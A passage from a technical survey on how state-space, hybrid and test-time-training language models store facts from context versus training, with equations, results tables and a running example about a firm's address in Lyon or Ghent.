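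The first items were recalled better because a small number of channels have gates that keep almost all earlier content. Airlangga and colleagues counted a channel as long-term memory if over 70% of its entries kept more than 0.7 of the earliest content to the end of the list. For a list of 500 tokens, that requires an average gate value of about 0.9993. When they set these channels' gates to zero at the first statement, recall of that statement fell sharply, while doing the same to randomly chosen channels had little effect. The empty starting state also seems to contribute, since filling one layer's state with random numbers beforehand improved recall of the middle items.

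The advantage of recent items was more fragile. Random tokens between the list and the question lowered accuracy at every position, especially for the latest statements. Repeating the same verb in every statement deepened the dip in accuracy at the middle positions. Repetitive input also lowered the step size, so the model may have written each new item more weakly.

In the example of the two claims about the firm's address, a state-space model could forget Ghent because the sentence came halfway through the document, however reliable its source. Transformers have similar position effects, but a transformer still has the middle sentence in its cache, and a better-worded question may retrieve it. A purely recurrent model that failed to store the sentence cannot retrieve it, however the question is worded. Such a model cannot return to the source text for either contextual information or trained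 knowledge, so that ability no longer distinguishes the two.

### Hybrid models

Adding a few ordinary attention layers restores that ability. Lahoti and colleagues trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on the same data and compared them on prompts of up to 2,048 tokens. Their hybrid had one attention layer for every five Mamba-3 layers. SWDE and FDA test how well a model extracts details from loosely structured text, and TQA tests question answering.

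| Accuracy (%) | SWDE | FDA | TQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 48.9 | 58.4 | 67.5 |
| Mamba-3 alone | 28.5 | 23.4 | 64.5 |
| Hybrid | 58.5 | 65.9 | 64.8 |

The purely recurrent model was about half as accurate as the transformer on extraction but only slightly less accurate on question answering. The hybrid did better than the transformer on both extraction tests.

Developers accept the extra attention layers because they need few of them. *Advancing Intelligent Sequence Modeling*, a survey by Somvanshi, Islam and colleagues (2025), reports that Jamba has seven Mamba layers for each attention layer. The key-value cache of a later version, Jamba-1.5, takes 9 GB at a context of 256,000 tokens, compared with 80 GB for a comparable transformer. *M²RNN* (2026) describes one attention layer in eight as common practice in production models and cites Jamba and IBM's Granite. Lahoti and colleagues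 wrote in March 2026 that transformers were still the industry standard but that Mamba-2 and Gated DeltaNet layers had become mainstream. The large hybrids they cite, including models from Kimi, NVIDIA and Tencent, date from 2025.

In a hybrid, both the cache and the recurrent state can hold the sentence about Ghent. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) found that the attention layers retrieve the answer using a query that the recurrent layers help construct. This held for both Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2 layers. A sentence can therefore be intact in the cache and still go unused if the recurrent layers produce a poor query.

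### Where the trained facts are

The state normally starts at zero for each text, so before the first token it contains nothing from training. A state-space model must therefore keep its trained facts in its slow weights. Sen Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024) looked for these facts in Mamba-2.8B in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*. They ran the model on a prompt about the sport Michael Jordan played, then replaced his name with Pelé's, which changed the answer from basketball to soccer. They copied individual internal values from the first run into the second and measured how much each one restored the answer "basketball". Over 400 facts, the values that mattered were in the early and middle layers at the end of the person's name and in the late layers at the end of the prompt. The output of the recurrent step mattered strongly only in the late layers at the end of the prompt,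 which is also where attention matters in transformers.

They then changed facts with ROME, an editing method originally developed for transformers. It treats a trained matrix as a store of keys and values and adds an outer product Δ, so that

(W + Δ)k ≈ v

where k is the key for the subject and v is a value that makes the model give the new answer. This is the same kind of write that a fast-weight layer makes for each token, except that it goes into a slow matrix and so affects every later text. On 2,000 invented facts, the method worked in a range of early and middle layers. It worked best on the matrix that processes the layer's output after the recurrent step. The best edits carried over to rewordings and mostly left similar subjects alone. But an edit counted as effective if the new answer merely became more probable than the old one, which is a much weaker standard than Slocum and colleagues'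 tests of depth.

An editor could thus replace "Lyon" in Mamba's slow weights without touching the state. While the model runs, however, the state contains more than the document supplied. When Sen Sharma and colleagues blocked the information that the subject's tokens pass forward through the recurrent path in layers 43 to 48, the correct answer became less probable. Earlier layers had apparently already added trained associations to the subject's representation. The state can therefore carry a recalled "Lyon" alongside the document's "Ghent", and both reach the later tokens by the same route.

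### How context and training combine

In *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers*, Wang, Tse and Zhu (2025) compared seven models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. They used 17 tasks that draw mainly on trained knowledge, such as naming a country's capital, where the examples in the prompt only have to indicate what to retrieve. Another 16 tasks required a judgment about a passage, such as whether it was hate speech. They also ran these 16 tasks with the labels swapped by a fixed rule, so that a hateful passage was labelled "non-hate", and counted the swapped label as correct. The scores run from 0 to 100 and give every answer category equal weight.

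| Model | Type | Swapped labels, no examples | Swapped labels, 32 examples | Trained knowledge, no examples | Trained knowledge, 32 correct examples | Trained knowledge, 32 wrong examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Transformer | 37.7 | 44.8 | 24.8 | 68.4 | 5.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Transformer | 38.5 | 46.5 | 36.1 | 69.8 | 13.2 |
| Gemma-3-1B | Transformer | 35.6 | 44.8 | 24.2 | 72.9 | 15.6 |
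| Mamba-1.4B | State-space | 35.2 | 42.6 | 13.9 | 62.8 | 19.3 |
| Mamba2-1.3B | State-space | 35.8 | 41.3 | 20.5 | 61.5 | 15.8 |
| Hymba-1.5B | Hybrid | 34.6 | 42.9 | 23.1 | 61.1 | 7.1 |
| Zamba2-1.2B | Hybrid | 34.4 | 41.6 | 25.0 | 63.0 | 11.6 |

All seven models learned the swapped labels to some extent, gaining 5.5 to 9.2 points, so a recurrent state can evidently take in a rule that contradicts the usual meaning of words. But the test is weak evidence about overriding a firm belief, because the models had hardly any preference to override. Without examples, they scored about as well on the swapped labels as on the true ones, or better. Llama, for instance, scored 27.7 on the true labels and 38.5 on the swapped ones.

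The wrong examples in the last column create a clearer conflict. Every model's score with correct examples shows that it could retrieve much of the trained knowledge, yet all of them scored below 20 with wrong examples. Mamba kept the most correct answers and Qwen the fewest, which could mean that Mamba relies more on its training or that it learns less from its context. Scores also overlap across architectures, with Gemma and Mamba-2 almost equal.

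To find the layers responsible, Wang and colleagues averaged each head's output over many prompts for the same task. Adding this average, called a function vector, to a prompt without examples can make a model perform the task. In both hybrids, the vectors that helped retrieve trained knowledge came mainly from attention, even though Zamba2 has only 6 attention layers and 37 Mamba-2 layers. Vectors from the Mamba layers alone helped only slightly. In Hymba, however, which runs attention and Mamba side by side in every layer, disabling the Mamba head in the first layer damaged retrieval more than disabling any other head.

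Function vectors were first found in attention heads, and the method may miss information that a recurrent layer stores in another form. The purely recurrent Mamba-2 learned from the examples in its prompt but hardly responded to added vectors. The vectors had a weaker and less consistent effect across the architectures on the passage tasks, which are closer to reading a document about Ghent. On these tasks, vectors from the hybrids' Mamba layers lowered the scores.

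## Models that train on their context while they run

The delta rule takes one step of gradient descent per token on a single matrix, which serves as the memory. In 2024, Sun and colleagues replaced the matrix with a small neural network that trains on the text as the model processes it. They called this a test-time training layer, after an older practice of adjusting a model to each test input before it makes a prediction.

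### Predicting each value from its key

A test-time training layer still has slow weights that turn each token into a key, a value and a query. Its fast weights W belong to a small network f. For each token, the layer measures how far f is from returning the token's value when given its key:

ℓₜ(W) = ‖f(kₜ; W) − vₜ‖²

It then takes a gradient step to reduce that error, and feeds the query to the updated network:

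Wₜ = Wₜ₋₁ − η∇ℓₜ(Wₜ₋₁)

yₜ = f(qₜ; Wₜ)

Tandon, Dalal and colleagues call this family key-value binding in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (2025). In TTT-MLP, one of Sun and colleagues' two versions, f is a two-layer network, f(k) = Bφ(Ak), where φ is a nonlinear function. Reading a document about Ghent changes both A, which determines which features of a key the memory responds to, and B, which determines what it returns for them. Because φ is nonlinear, the network can in principle hold more unrelated facts than a single matrix with keys of the same length.

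The model now has two nested training loops. As Cai, Hu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Universal Test-Time Training*, the inner loop updates W. It runs both during training and in use, and restarts from the same weights for each new text. The outer loop runs only during training. It measures how well the whole model predicts text after the inner updates, and adjusts the slow weights to improve that result. The slow weights here include the step sizes, the starting point W₀, and the matrices that produce keys, values and queries. As with the delta rule, only the outer loss depends on whether the model predicted the text correctly.

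The delta-rule layer described earlier started with an empty matrix, whereas the weights here start with values learned in training. A query therefore returns trained content even before the first token, and the context then rewrites the weights that hold it.

### One regression problem behind several architectures

Wang, Shi and Fox (2025), in *Test-time regression*, show that key-value binding also describes layers that nobody designed with it in mind. Any layer that recalls values from keys is looking for a function m with m(kᵢ) ≈ vᵢ for the tokens so far, which is a regression problem:

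minimize ½ Σ γᵢ‖vᵢ − m(kᵢ)‖²

A designer chooses how much each pair counts (the weights γᵢ), what kind of function m may be, and how the layer searches for a good m.

Suppose m is a matrix, all pairs count equally, and there are enough different keys to determine the answer. The exact solution is then

W = VKᵀ(KKᵀ)⁻¹

For the earlier example, with the keys (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) and the values 2 and 5, this gives (2, 4.75), which returns both values correctly. Linear attention keeps VKᵀ but leaves out the second factor, which corrects for the overlap between keys, so it gives (5, 4) and returns both values incorrectly. Wang, Shi and Fox therefore describe linear attention as a suboptimal form of least squares. If γᵢ shrinks for older tokens, leaving out the second factor gives the decaying update of Mamba-2.

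Gradient descent is a cheaper way to search. If f is a matrix and each step starts from the latest W, the update is the delta rule, and the layer is DeltaNet. Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *DeltaTTT*, work out what happens if the layer instead computes every gradient at the starting matrix W₀:

Wₜ = W₀ + Σ ηᵢ(vᵢ − W₀kᵢ)kᵢᵀ

With W₀ = 0 and ηᵢ = 1, only the terms vᵢkᵢᵀ remain, which gives linear attention. DeltaNet and linear attention thus minimize the same loss, but only DeltaNet's writes depend on earlier writes.

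Softmax attention fits no weights at all. *Switching Linear Attention* (2026) classes it as a nonparametric kernel smoother, a statistical method that keeps every example and answers a query with an average of the stored values, weighted by how near their keys are:

y = Σ vᵢ exp(kᵢ·q) / Σ exp(kᵢ·q)

That is the attention formula from the beginning, with the softmax written out. Statisticians count such methods as learning, just as they count fitting a line. On this view, an ordinary transformer that reads about Ghent has also learned from an example. It keeps the example, whereas a fast-weight layer uses it to update W and then discards it.

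### What the newer designs change

A nonlinear network is slow to train on a text because each gradient depends on the current weights, so the layer has to finish one token's update before it can compute the next. TTT-MLP avoids this by taking tokens in blocks and computing every gradient in a block from the weights the layer had when the block began. According to *ParaTTT* (Loo, Tumma and colleagues, 2026), Titans keeps the blocks and adds momentum, which carries part of each update into the next, and weight decay, which shrinks old content. LaCT (large-chunk test-time training) uses blocks of thousands of tokens and adds a sliding window of ordinary attention for the nearby text.

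When a document contradicts itself, what remains in a model's weights can depend on where a block boundary falls. If a single matrix starts at zero and writes at full strength, and the sentences about Lyon and Ghent fall in the same block, both gradients are computed from the empty matrix. Neither corrects the other, so the address returns (1, 1), the same tie as under the additive rule. If the sentence about Ghent came one block later, its update would replace Lyon. In a real model, the attention window covers the block, so the model can read both sentences directly for a while, and their keys may differ because of the words around them.

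Finer updates should make a better memory. Loo and colleagues approximate token-by-token updating by guessing all the gradients at once and then refining the guess. On texts of 4,000 tokens, this was 32 times faster than TTT-MLP's block-by-block updating for the same error. Their models, with up to 1.3 billion parameters, also recalled details better than Mamba-2 and Gated DeltaNet did.

Li and colleagues, however, found a case where taking earlier writes into account reduced accuracy. In a model derived from LaCT, accuracy on retrieval tests was 28.3% when updates built on earlier blocks and 37.9% when they ignored them. They then trained a plain matrix and a two-layer network on the same fixed set of keys and values. The matrix could fit them better after a single pass, and the network did better only after further passes, which a model reading a text does not get. Their own design, which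 gives each of the two layers its own delta rule with the same value as the target, reached 50.5% accuracy. A more powerful memory is therefore not necessarily more accurate, because it also has to learn from a single reading.

Cai and colleagues gave all layers a single set of fast weights to share, so a layer near the output can store something that a layer near the input reads in the next block. At 760 million parameters, this raised accuracy on RULER, a set of synthetic tests on long texts, by 2.1 points to 27.9%. That is still low, but it was the best result among the models they tested with a fixed-size memory.

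In all of these designs the memory is an extra component. In-Place TTT, which Feng and colleagues proposed in 2026, writes instead to matrices that a pretrained transformer already has. A feed-forward layer computes a list of features for each token and multiplies it by an output matrix, W_down. In-Place TTT uses the features as the key and adds outer products to W_down, with a learned mixture of neighboring activations as the value. Ouyang, Cai and Hu (2026), in *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction*, changed the value to the model's own internal state at the next token, so that each write pushes the layer toward what the text did next. When the model is in use, they compute one correction for the whole prompt, or for its last 8,192 tokens if it is longer:

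minimize ‖Y − (W_down + ΔW)X‖² + λ‖ΔW‖²

X contains the features, Y contains the targets, and the last term keeps the change small. The model generates its answer using W_down plus a scaled ΔW, and the software then restores the original matrix.

After further training to prepare it for such writes, Llama-3.1-8B gained 3.9 points on RULER and 5.6 points on questions about long real documents. The model keeps its full cache of the prompt, so these gains add to what ordinary attention provides. In-Place TTT did not improve on the original models under matched conditions.

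Ouyang and colleagues' correction acts directly on a trained matrix, which a delta-rule write does not. The regression starts from what W_down already returns and fits the difference between that output and the target. If W_down contributes to the answer "Lyon", the document can change that contribution in W_down itself.

### TTT-E2E: the training loss, applied to the prompt

Key-value binding trains f to return one of the network's internal vectors. Tandon and colleagues' TTT-E2E (end-to-end test-time training) drops keys and values from the inner loop and trains on the text itself.

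They introduce it with a deliberately crippled model, a transformer without any attention, which has to guess each token from the previous one alone. Its only chance of remembering anything earlier is to change its weights as it reads:

ℓₜ(W) = −log p(xₜ | xₜ₋₁; W)

Wₜ = Wₜ₋₁ − η∇ℓₜ(Wₜ₋₁)

This is the same update used in pretraining, applied to the user's document. Earlier researchers had done this with ordinary trained models and called it dynamic evaluation. It helped the weakened model only slightly, because ordinary training prepares weights to predict well as they are, not after an update.

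The remedy is an outer loop that chooses the starting weights W₀ by their results after the updates. It minimizes

L(W₀) = (1/T) Σ ℓₜ(Wₜ₋₁)

Each Wₜ₋₁ results from earlier gradient steps, so minimizing L requires gradients of gradients. This is a form of meta-learning, or learning to learn. With starting weights trained this way, the model without attention predicted 128-token texts almost as well as one with full attention.

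The full-sized model puts attention back, but only over a sliding window of 8,000 tokens. It updates its weights once every 1,000 tokens, using the average gradient over that batch. The window has to be at least as long as the batch, since the weights contain nothing yet from the batch the model is reading. Tandon and colleagues also restricted what the updates may touch:

- Only the feed-forward layers, or MLPs, change. Updating the attention, normalization and embedding layers as well made the outer loop unstable.
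- Only the last quarter of the transformer blocks change. In a model with 24 blocks, updating one or three was too few for it to keep pace with full attention as texts grew longer. Updating six was enough, and twelve did about as well as six.
- Each updated block has a second MLP that stays frozen, as a safe store for what the model learned in pretraining. Narrower MLPs throughout the network keep the total number of parameters the same.

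The frozen MLP is meant to protect trained knowledge that the context could otherwise damage. It probably helps, but Tandon and colleagues did not run the model without it or check whether the model retains particular trained facts after a long document.

This model learns Ghent from the document in almost the same way that it learned Lyon in pretraining. When the document states that the office is in Ghent, a gradient step makes "Ghent" more probable after those words. The step uses the same loss as pretraining, starts from trained weights, and changes the same kind of layer that stores facts in an ordinary transformer. One difference is depth, since TTT-E2E updates only the last feed-forward layers, whereas the middle ones processed the subject of a fact in the experiments by Meng and colleagues described at the outset. The amount of training also differs, because a ten-token sentence supplies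 about a hundredth of one averaged step, while a fact may appear many times in pretraining.

The model also trains on its own output. After generating 1,000 tokens, it takes a gradient step on them as it would on the user's text, so it would train on a wrong address in its own answer just as it would on a correct one in the document. Tandon and colleagues had the model continue book extracts for 8,000 tokens and used another language model to measure how predictable the continuations were. TTT-E2E did better than full attention, but the test was not designed to show whether errors build up.

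### Prediction at 128,000 tokens

At 760 million parameters and a context of 8,000 tokens, replacing the key-value loss with the next-token loss slightly but clearly lowered perplexity, from 16.7 with key-value binding to 16.5 with TTT-E2E. The window-attention model had a perplexity of about 16.9.

The main results come from models with 3 billion parameters trained on 164 billion tokens. Tandon and colleagues pretrained them on web text at 8,000 tokens, then fine-tuned separate versions on books at lengths of up to 128,000. At the longest setting, sliding-window attention alone predicted worst of all the methods, but adding TTT-E2E made it the best, slightly ahead of full attention. Mamba-2 and Gated DeltaNet, each combined with the same window, did worse relative to full attention as the texts got longer. TTT-E2E also processed a 128,000-token prompt 2.7 times as fast as full attention,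 but took 3.4 times as long to train at 8,000 tokens.

Some of TTT-E2E's lead over full attention cannot come from the context, because it was already ahead within the first 1,000 tokens, before it had made any updates. Most of its total advantage came from early in the text. Tandon and colleagues suggest that its weights are easier to get right because they need to suit only the next batch before later updates adapt them, while frozen weights must suit everything that might follow. A model with the same attention window but no updates fell behind TTT-E2E as texts grew longer, which is better evidence that the updates themselves help.

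Even that comparison does not show that gradient descent causes the gain. The 760-million-parameter version of TTT-E2E rewrites 88 million numbers, and *Triadic Linear Attention* (2026) points out that many test-time training methods have much larger states than competing linear-attention layers. Enlarging the state alone substantially improved linear attention, so some of the gain from test-time training may come from its larger state.

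### What the updated weights did not recall

A model can have a lower average loss and still have forgotten a particular fact, so Tandon and colleagues also gave the 3-billion-parameter models needle-in-a-haystack tests, in which the model must repeat a short string hidden in a long, unrelated text. In the simplest version, the string is a pass-key. The table shows the share of pass-keys that each model found, except for the last column, which shows the calculated share of the text that an 8,000-token window covers.

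| Length of text (tokens) | Full attention | Five window layers per full-attention layer | Sliding window alone | TTT-E2E | Share of text inside the window |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 16,000 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| 32,000 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| 64,000 | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| 128,000 | 0.99 | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

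If pass-keys are spread evenly through the text, a model that finds only those still inside its window should score the fraction of the text that the window covers. Sliding-window attention and TTT-E2E both scored within 0.04 of that fraction at every length. At 128,000 tokens, the window covers about 6% of the text, and TTT-E2E found 6% of the pass-keys. Updating its weights on the other 94% of the text added no exact recall that this test could measure. The harder versions of the test gave similar results. With a number hidden in the text, full attention scored 0.86 at 128,000 tokens, while TTT-E2E and sliding-window attention both scored 0.05.

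Tandon and colleagues accept this as a consequence of compression, which discards details that seem irrelevant. A pass-key is deliberately irrelevant, and the model might be better at retaining an address that matters throughout a contract. Still, based on this evidence, we should expect the model to be better at predicting similar documents 8,000 tokens after the sentence about Ghent, but unable to give the address.

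Other models with fast weights can recall text from outside their window. Li and colleagues trained models with about half a billion parameters and a window of only 512 tokens, or 1.6% of a 32,000-token text. At that length DeltaNet found 91.8% of the pass-keys, Gated DeltaNet 98.8% and their own model 99.8%, so the fast weights must have carried them. With a hidden number instead of a pass-key, all three fell to 5% or less at 32,000 tokens, although their own model still scored 93.4% at 4,000. TTT-E2E's failure therefore looks partly like a product of its training. Its window was as long as its pretraining texts, so it had nothing outside the window to recall until the brief fine-tuning stage. Gated DeltaNet also did no better than the window alone would allow in Tandon and colleagues' setup.

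The inner loss may matter as well. *GradMem* (2026) describes a model that stores its context in a memory of 1,024 numbers by taking gradient steps to reduce the error in reconstructing that context. In tests of exact key-value retrieval on very small models, one step made it about as accurate as TTT-Linear, the version of test-time training in which f is a linear map. With more steps it did best overall, even though LaCT's memory had about 49,000 numbers. Gradient descent can evidently store exact details when it takes several steps toward reconstructing the whole text.

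### Do these layers memorize?

The recall results raise a doubt about the usual description, in which the inner loop memorizes key-value pairs and the query looks them up. In *Test-Time Training with KV Binding Is Secretly Linear Attention*, Liu, Elflein and colleagues (2026) argue that this description is wrong for key-value binding. They experimented mainly with LaCT and ViTTT, a similar design for images.

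In their most striking experiment, they trained a language model from scratch with gradient ascent instead of descent in the inner loop, so that every update made f worse at returning the value for a key. Its perplexity was 16.19, against 16.43 for the normal version. Feeding the memory the key instead of the query also made little difference, with a perplexity of 16.18. When they gave trained models extra inner steps at run time, the inner loss usually went down while the models' predictions got worse.

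To explain this, they rewrote the update. Suppose that the last layer of f is linear and has no added constant, so that f(x) = Wφ(x), where φ stands for all the earlier layers. A gradient step on any loss L then changes W by an outer product:

W ← W + gφ(k)ᵀ, with g = −η ∂L/∂f

Over a whole text these changes add up, and the output has the form of linear attention:

yₜ = (W₀ + Σ gᵢφ(kᵢ)ᵀ) φ(qₜ)

Here g serves as the value and φ(k) as the key. In the full method, the inner loop also updates the earlier layers, which changes φ, so this is linear attention in a broad sense. LaCT's inner loss is −v·f(k), which gives g = ηv. Replacing gradient descent with ascent changes g to −ηv, and the outer loop can train the surrounding weights to undo the minus sign.

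Liu and colleagues also removed LaCT's features one at a time. Updating only the last layer of f improved perplexity from 16.43 to 15.93. Once they had removed everything that distinguishes LaCT from standard linear attention, perplexity was 16.80, only 0.37 worse than the original, and the layer ran many times faster. Many of the features that designers added to make the memory more faithful therefore do little for prediction.

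Whether the layers memorize is a separate question, and *Test-Time Training with KV Binding Is Secretly Linear Attention* goes too far in arguing that they don't. Linear attention is itself a memory for pairs of keys and values. A matrix that contains (0, 1)kᵀ returns Ghent when given k, however we describe the process that put it there. The paper's plain-language summary concludes only that the picture of a temporary memory is incomplete.

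The ascent result has a similar weakness. Hu (2026), in *Error Correction in Trained TTT Layers*, proved that for losses like LaCT's, and under some conditions on the architecture, a layer trained by ascent has an exact equivalent trained by descent. The descent version starts from −W₀ in the last layer and reads the result with the opposite sign, so its outputs are identical. A memory that stores "minus Ghent" can still return "Ghent" if it flips the sign when reading. Equal performance after retraining therefore doesn't show that the layer has no memory.

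Hu instead reversed the sign of the inner updates in a model that had already been trained, TTT-Linear with 760 million parameters. Perplexity on about 100,000 tokens of *War and Peace* rose from 12.77 to 2,596. Switching off the inner updates raised it only to 54.18. These models depend heavily on both the content and the direction of what the inner loop writes.

The other two findings are also compatible with the layer acting as a memory. If the key replaces the query, the layer still looks up what earlier tokens with similar keys have stored. Tandon and colleagues made a similar simplification with almost no loss in performance. Liu and colleagues themselves attribute the damage from extra inner steps to a mismatch with training, since the outer loop had prepared the slow weights for fewer steps. Their evidence does refute a stronger belief that guided much of the design work, that a model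 predicts better the more exactly its inner network fits the keys and values.

For a document that corrects itself, it matters more whether the layer replaces old content or only adds to it. LaCT's loss contains no error term, so a write to its last layer does not subtract what the memory already returns. TTT-Linear and TTT-MLP use a squared error, but they normalize the prediction first. Hu showed that this normalization almost cancels the correcting part of the gradient at the start of training. In three trained models, the correcting part had grown to 25–32% of the size of the whole gradient. Removing it from TTT-Linear raised perplexity by only about 3%.

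The steps are also small. In the 760-million-parameter model, the typical write strength in each layer was between about 0.001 and 0.04. Under a plain delta rule with a strength of 0.01, one mention of Lyon followed by one of Ghent would leave Lyon at 0.0099 and Ghent at 0.01, which is nearly equal. The real layers do not follow the plain rule exactly, and Hu did not plant contradictory facts in the text, so how well the layers replace an outdated address has not been measured.

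These results don't settle the question for TTT-E2E. Liu and colleagues' theorems apply to key-value binding layers whose last layer is linear and has no added constant. Liu and colleagues expect the result to hold for Titans and a related design, Atlas, which they did not test. They exclude methods that train on the final prediction, as TTT-E2E does, and Hu also excludes TTT-E2E.

Part of the algebra carries over to TTT-E2E, because a gradient step on any linear layer is a sum of outer products, whatever the loss. The explanation for gradient ascent does not carry over. In LaCT, the value comes directly from the token, so the outer loop can reverse the sign with which the model reads the memory without changing the writes. In TTT-E2E, the gradient reaches an MLP through the same layers that read its output, so reversing the sign of the reading would also reverse the gradient. The update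 would still increase the next-token loss, which is the same loss used to evaluate the model.

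## Context as an implied weight change, and trained weights as stored examples

Test-time training changes weights inside the model, whereas a frozen transformer's weights stay the same when it reads a document. Yet Dherin and colleagues proved that, for any single question, some change to the frozen weights would have had exactly the same effect as the document. Conversely, a layer trained by gradient descent gives the same outputs as attention over a list of its training examples. Even in an ordinary model, then, the line between weights and context can mathematically be drawn in different places.

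### The weight change that a document implies

In a transformer block, the attention layer passes its output to a feed-forward layer, which begins by multiplying it by a trained matrix W. Let x be the last token of the question about the firm's address. Let a(C, x) be the attention output for x when the document C is in the context, and a(x) the output without the document. The model computes Wa(C, x). To get the same result without the document, we need a matrix M such that

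(W + M)a(x) = Wa(C, x)

One solution is

M = W(a(C, x) − a(x))a(x)ᵀ / ‖a(x)‖²

We can check this by multiplying M by a(x). The product a(x)ᵀa(x) equals ‖a(x)‖² and cancels the denominator, leaving W(a(C, x) − a(x)). Adding Wa(x) gives Wa(C, x). The rest of the feed-forward layer therefore has the same input in both cases and produces the same output.

Suppose, for example, that the vectors have one entry for Lyon and one for Ghent, and that W passes its input on unchanged. Without the document, a(x) is (2, 1), which favors Lyon, and with it, a(C, x) is (1, 2), which favors Ghent. The difference is (−1, 1) and ‖a(x)‖² is 5, so M has the rows (−0.4, −0.2) and (0.4, 0.2). The patched matrix W + M has the rows (0.6, −0.2) and (0.4, 1.2). It maps (2, 1) to (1, 2), so the model answers "Ghent" without the document in its context.

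Infinitely many other matrices would work. Dherin and colleagues proved that theirs is the smallest, measured by the sum of its squared entries, and that it leaves W's output unchanged for any vector orthogonal to a(x). Their matrix is an outer product, like a fast-weight write or a ROME edit.

Real blocks also have a skip connection, which adds the attention output directly to the output of the feed-forward layer, so the document's effect partly bypasses W. Dherin and colleagues correct for this by adding the difference a(C, x) − a(x) to the block's bias, a trained vector that the block adds to its output. Once the first block's output matches, the second block receives the right input, and the same correction works for it and every later block. In a ten-layer transformer trained on linear regression, the patched model without the context matched the original with it to about one part in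 a million. The proof requires only a layer whose output depends on the context, so it also covers state-space models and other recurrent layers.

### The test on Gemma and Falcon

Many current models have no bias to absorb the skip connection. In *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks*, Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues (2026) found a substitute for the bias in Gemma, Google's family of open models. Gemma's feed-forward layer has two input matrices, and each gets a patch of the form above. A trained vector that scales each entry of the layer's output absorbs the rest.

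They also worked out the general conditions for an exact patch. Weight changes must be able to compensate for any change in the block's input and to shift its output by any amount. Llama, Mistral, Qwen and several other families meet both conditions, as long as certain activations are nonzero. A block would fail if it ended by rescaling its output to a fixed length with no trained scale afterward, but no real architecture does this.

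For the main test, Goldwaser and colleagues asked Gemma 3 1B for a one-sentence weather forecast for Mars, in the voice of a slightly annoyed robot. The patched copy was not given this prompt. Before each new token, their software recomputed the patches to absorb the prompt and everything generated so far. With 32-bit numbers, the two copies produced the same token every time. With less precise 16-bit numbers, they agreed on 87.5% of tokens, because the patch involves dividing by values near zero. A more stable version restored agreement to 100%. The method also worked on Gemma 3 4B with an image in the context, and Falcon 7B matched perfectly even at 16 bits.

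These tests confirm that the arithmetic holds in real models. The agreement should be the same for a false document or a page of nonsense, because the patch reproduces whatever effect the context had.

### A new patch for every question

Computing M requires a(C, x), which comes from running the model on the document and the question together. The patch therefore describes the document's effect for one question only, and computing the patch for the next question still requires the document.

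Keeping the old patch for other prompts would not help. Suppose another wording of the address question gives (2, 0) without the document and (0.5, 1.5) with it. The patched matrix turns (2, 0) into (1.2, 0.8), so the model answers Lyon instead of Ghent. A question about a different firm in Lyon, which the document never mentions, might give (3, 1). The patch turns that into (1.6, 2.4), so the model wrongly places that firm in Ghent. If a belief is a consistent pattern across many differently worded prompts, this patch reproduces an answer but not the belief.

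The theorem also obscures a difference between architectures. In linear attention, the document's whole contribution is stored in the fast-weight matrix Σ vᵢkᵢᵀ, which is the same for every question.

With a softmax, the matrix changes from question to question. Chlon and Huang (2026), in *When Thoughts Become Memory*, give an exact formula for it. In its simplest case, it rewrites the weighted sum of values, before attention divides by the total weight, as

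Σ exp(q·kᵢ)vᵢ = Σ vᵢ + [Σ φ(q·kᵢ)vᵢkᵢᵀ]q, with φ(s) = (eˢ − 1)/s

The bracket contains the same outer products as linear attention, but each has its own step size, φ(q·kᵢ). That step size is 1 when the query's score against the key is 0 (the limit of the formula), 1.7 when it is 1, and 13.4 when it is 4. So the key-value cache acts as a write to a weight matrix whose step sizes depend on the query. Fine-tuning, or any other static edit, can only write a version with fixed step sizes.

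The error from freezing the step sizes depends on the text. Suppose a document has 100 tokens with mutually orthogonal keys, where one token gives the firm's address and another its founder. Each question scores 4 against the token that answers it and 0 against the other 99. Real attention gives the founder's token 36% of the weight for the founder question. If we freeze the step sizes at their values for the address question, in both the sum and the total weight, that share drops to 5%.

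Chlon and Huang also prove a lower bound on the information that a permanent replacement for the document must store. If a fixed state reproduces the model's answers to a set of questions to within ε bits, it must store at least I − ε bits about the document, where I is the information those answers carry about it. A patch recomputed for each question avoids this requirement only because the document is still available to supply the information.

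Researchers have tried to build such fixed replacements from the implied patches. Dherin and colleagues computed the exact patches for up to 100 queries, then found the single matrix closest to all of them. In a one-layer model trained on linear regression, a matrix fitted to a few queries did badly on new ones, but the gap narrowed as they added more. *Transmuting prompts into weights* (2025) similarly combines a prompt's effects over many examples into one vector and one matrix. These fixed replacements are much better candidates for a stored belief than the exact patches, but they are approximations, and their accuracy has to be tested by experiment.

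### Can an equivalence show anything about belief?

An obvious reason to doubt it is that the derivation doesn't depend on C being a document or on the model understanding it. Random noise added to the attention output would also have an exact patch. Dherin and colleagues say their result holds for any weights, including those of an untrained network, which has no beliefs about any firm.

They also show that the patches for successive tokens follow a form of gradient descent, but they concede that this form comes free. Take any sequence of matrices in which step i adds some Gᵢ. With a step size of h, that sequence is gradient descent on the loss

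Lᵢ(W) = −trace(GᵢᵀW)/h

because the gradient of this loss is −Gᵢ/h. Anyone can construct the loss after the fact from the change it is supposed to explain, so its existence is no evidence of learning.

Another equivalence doesn't depend on the question, but it is just as trivial. Attention, V · softmax(Kᵀq), multiplies the query by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function and multiplies by a second matrix, as a simple feed-forward layer does to its input. *HyperMLP* (2026) works this out for a form of attention that replaces the softmax with ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero. For a fixed context, the head has the form of a two-layer network with one hidden unit per token. Described this way, the cached keys and values are weights, and the sentence about Ghent has added a few units to the network. But the sentence still disappears when the conversation ends, and no other copy of the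 model has it.

The best reply to the doubt is that an implied weight change always exists, but it need not resemble the change that training on the same text would make. A measurable resemblance would therefore be informative. Dherin and colleagues gave one copy of a model regression examples in its context and fine-tuned the feed-forward weights of another copy on the same examples. Error on new inputs fell in much the same way for both copies, and the implied changes pointed in nearly the same direction as the changes from fine-tuning.

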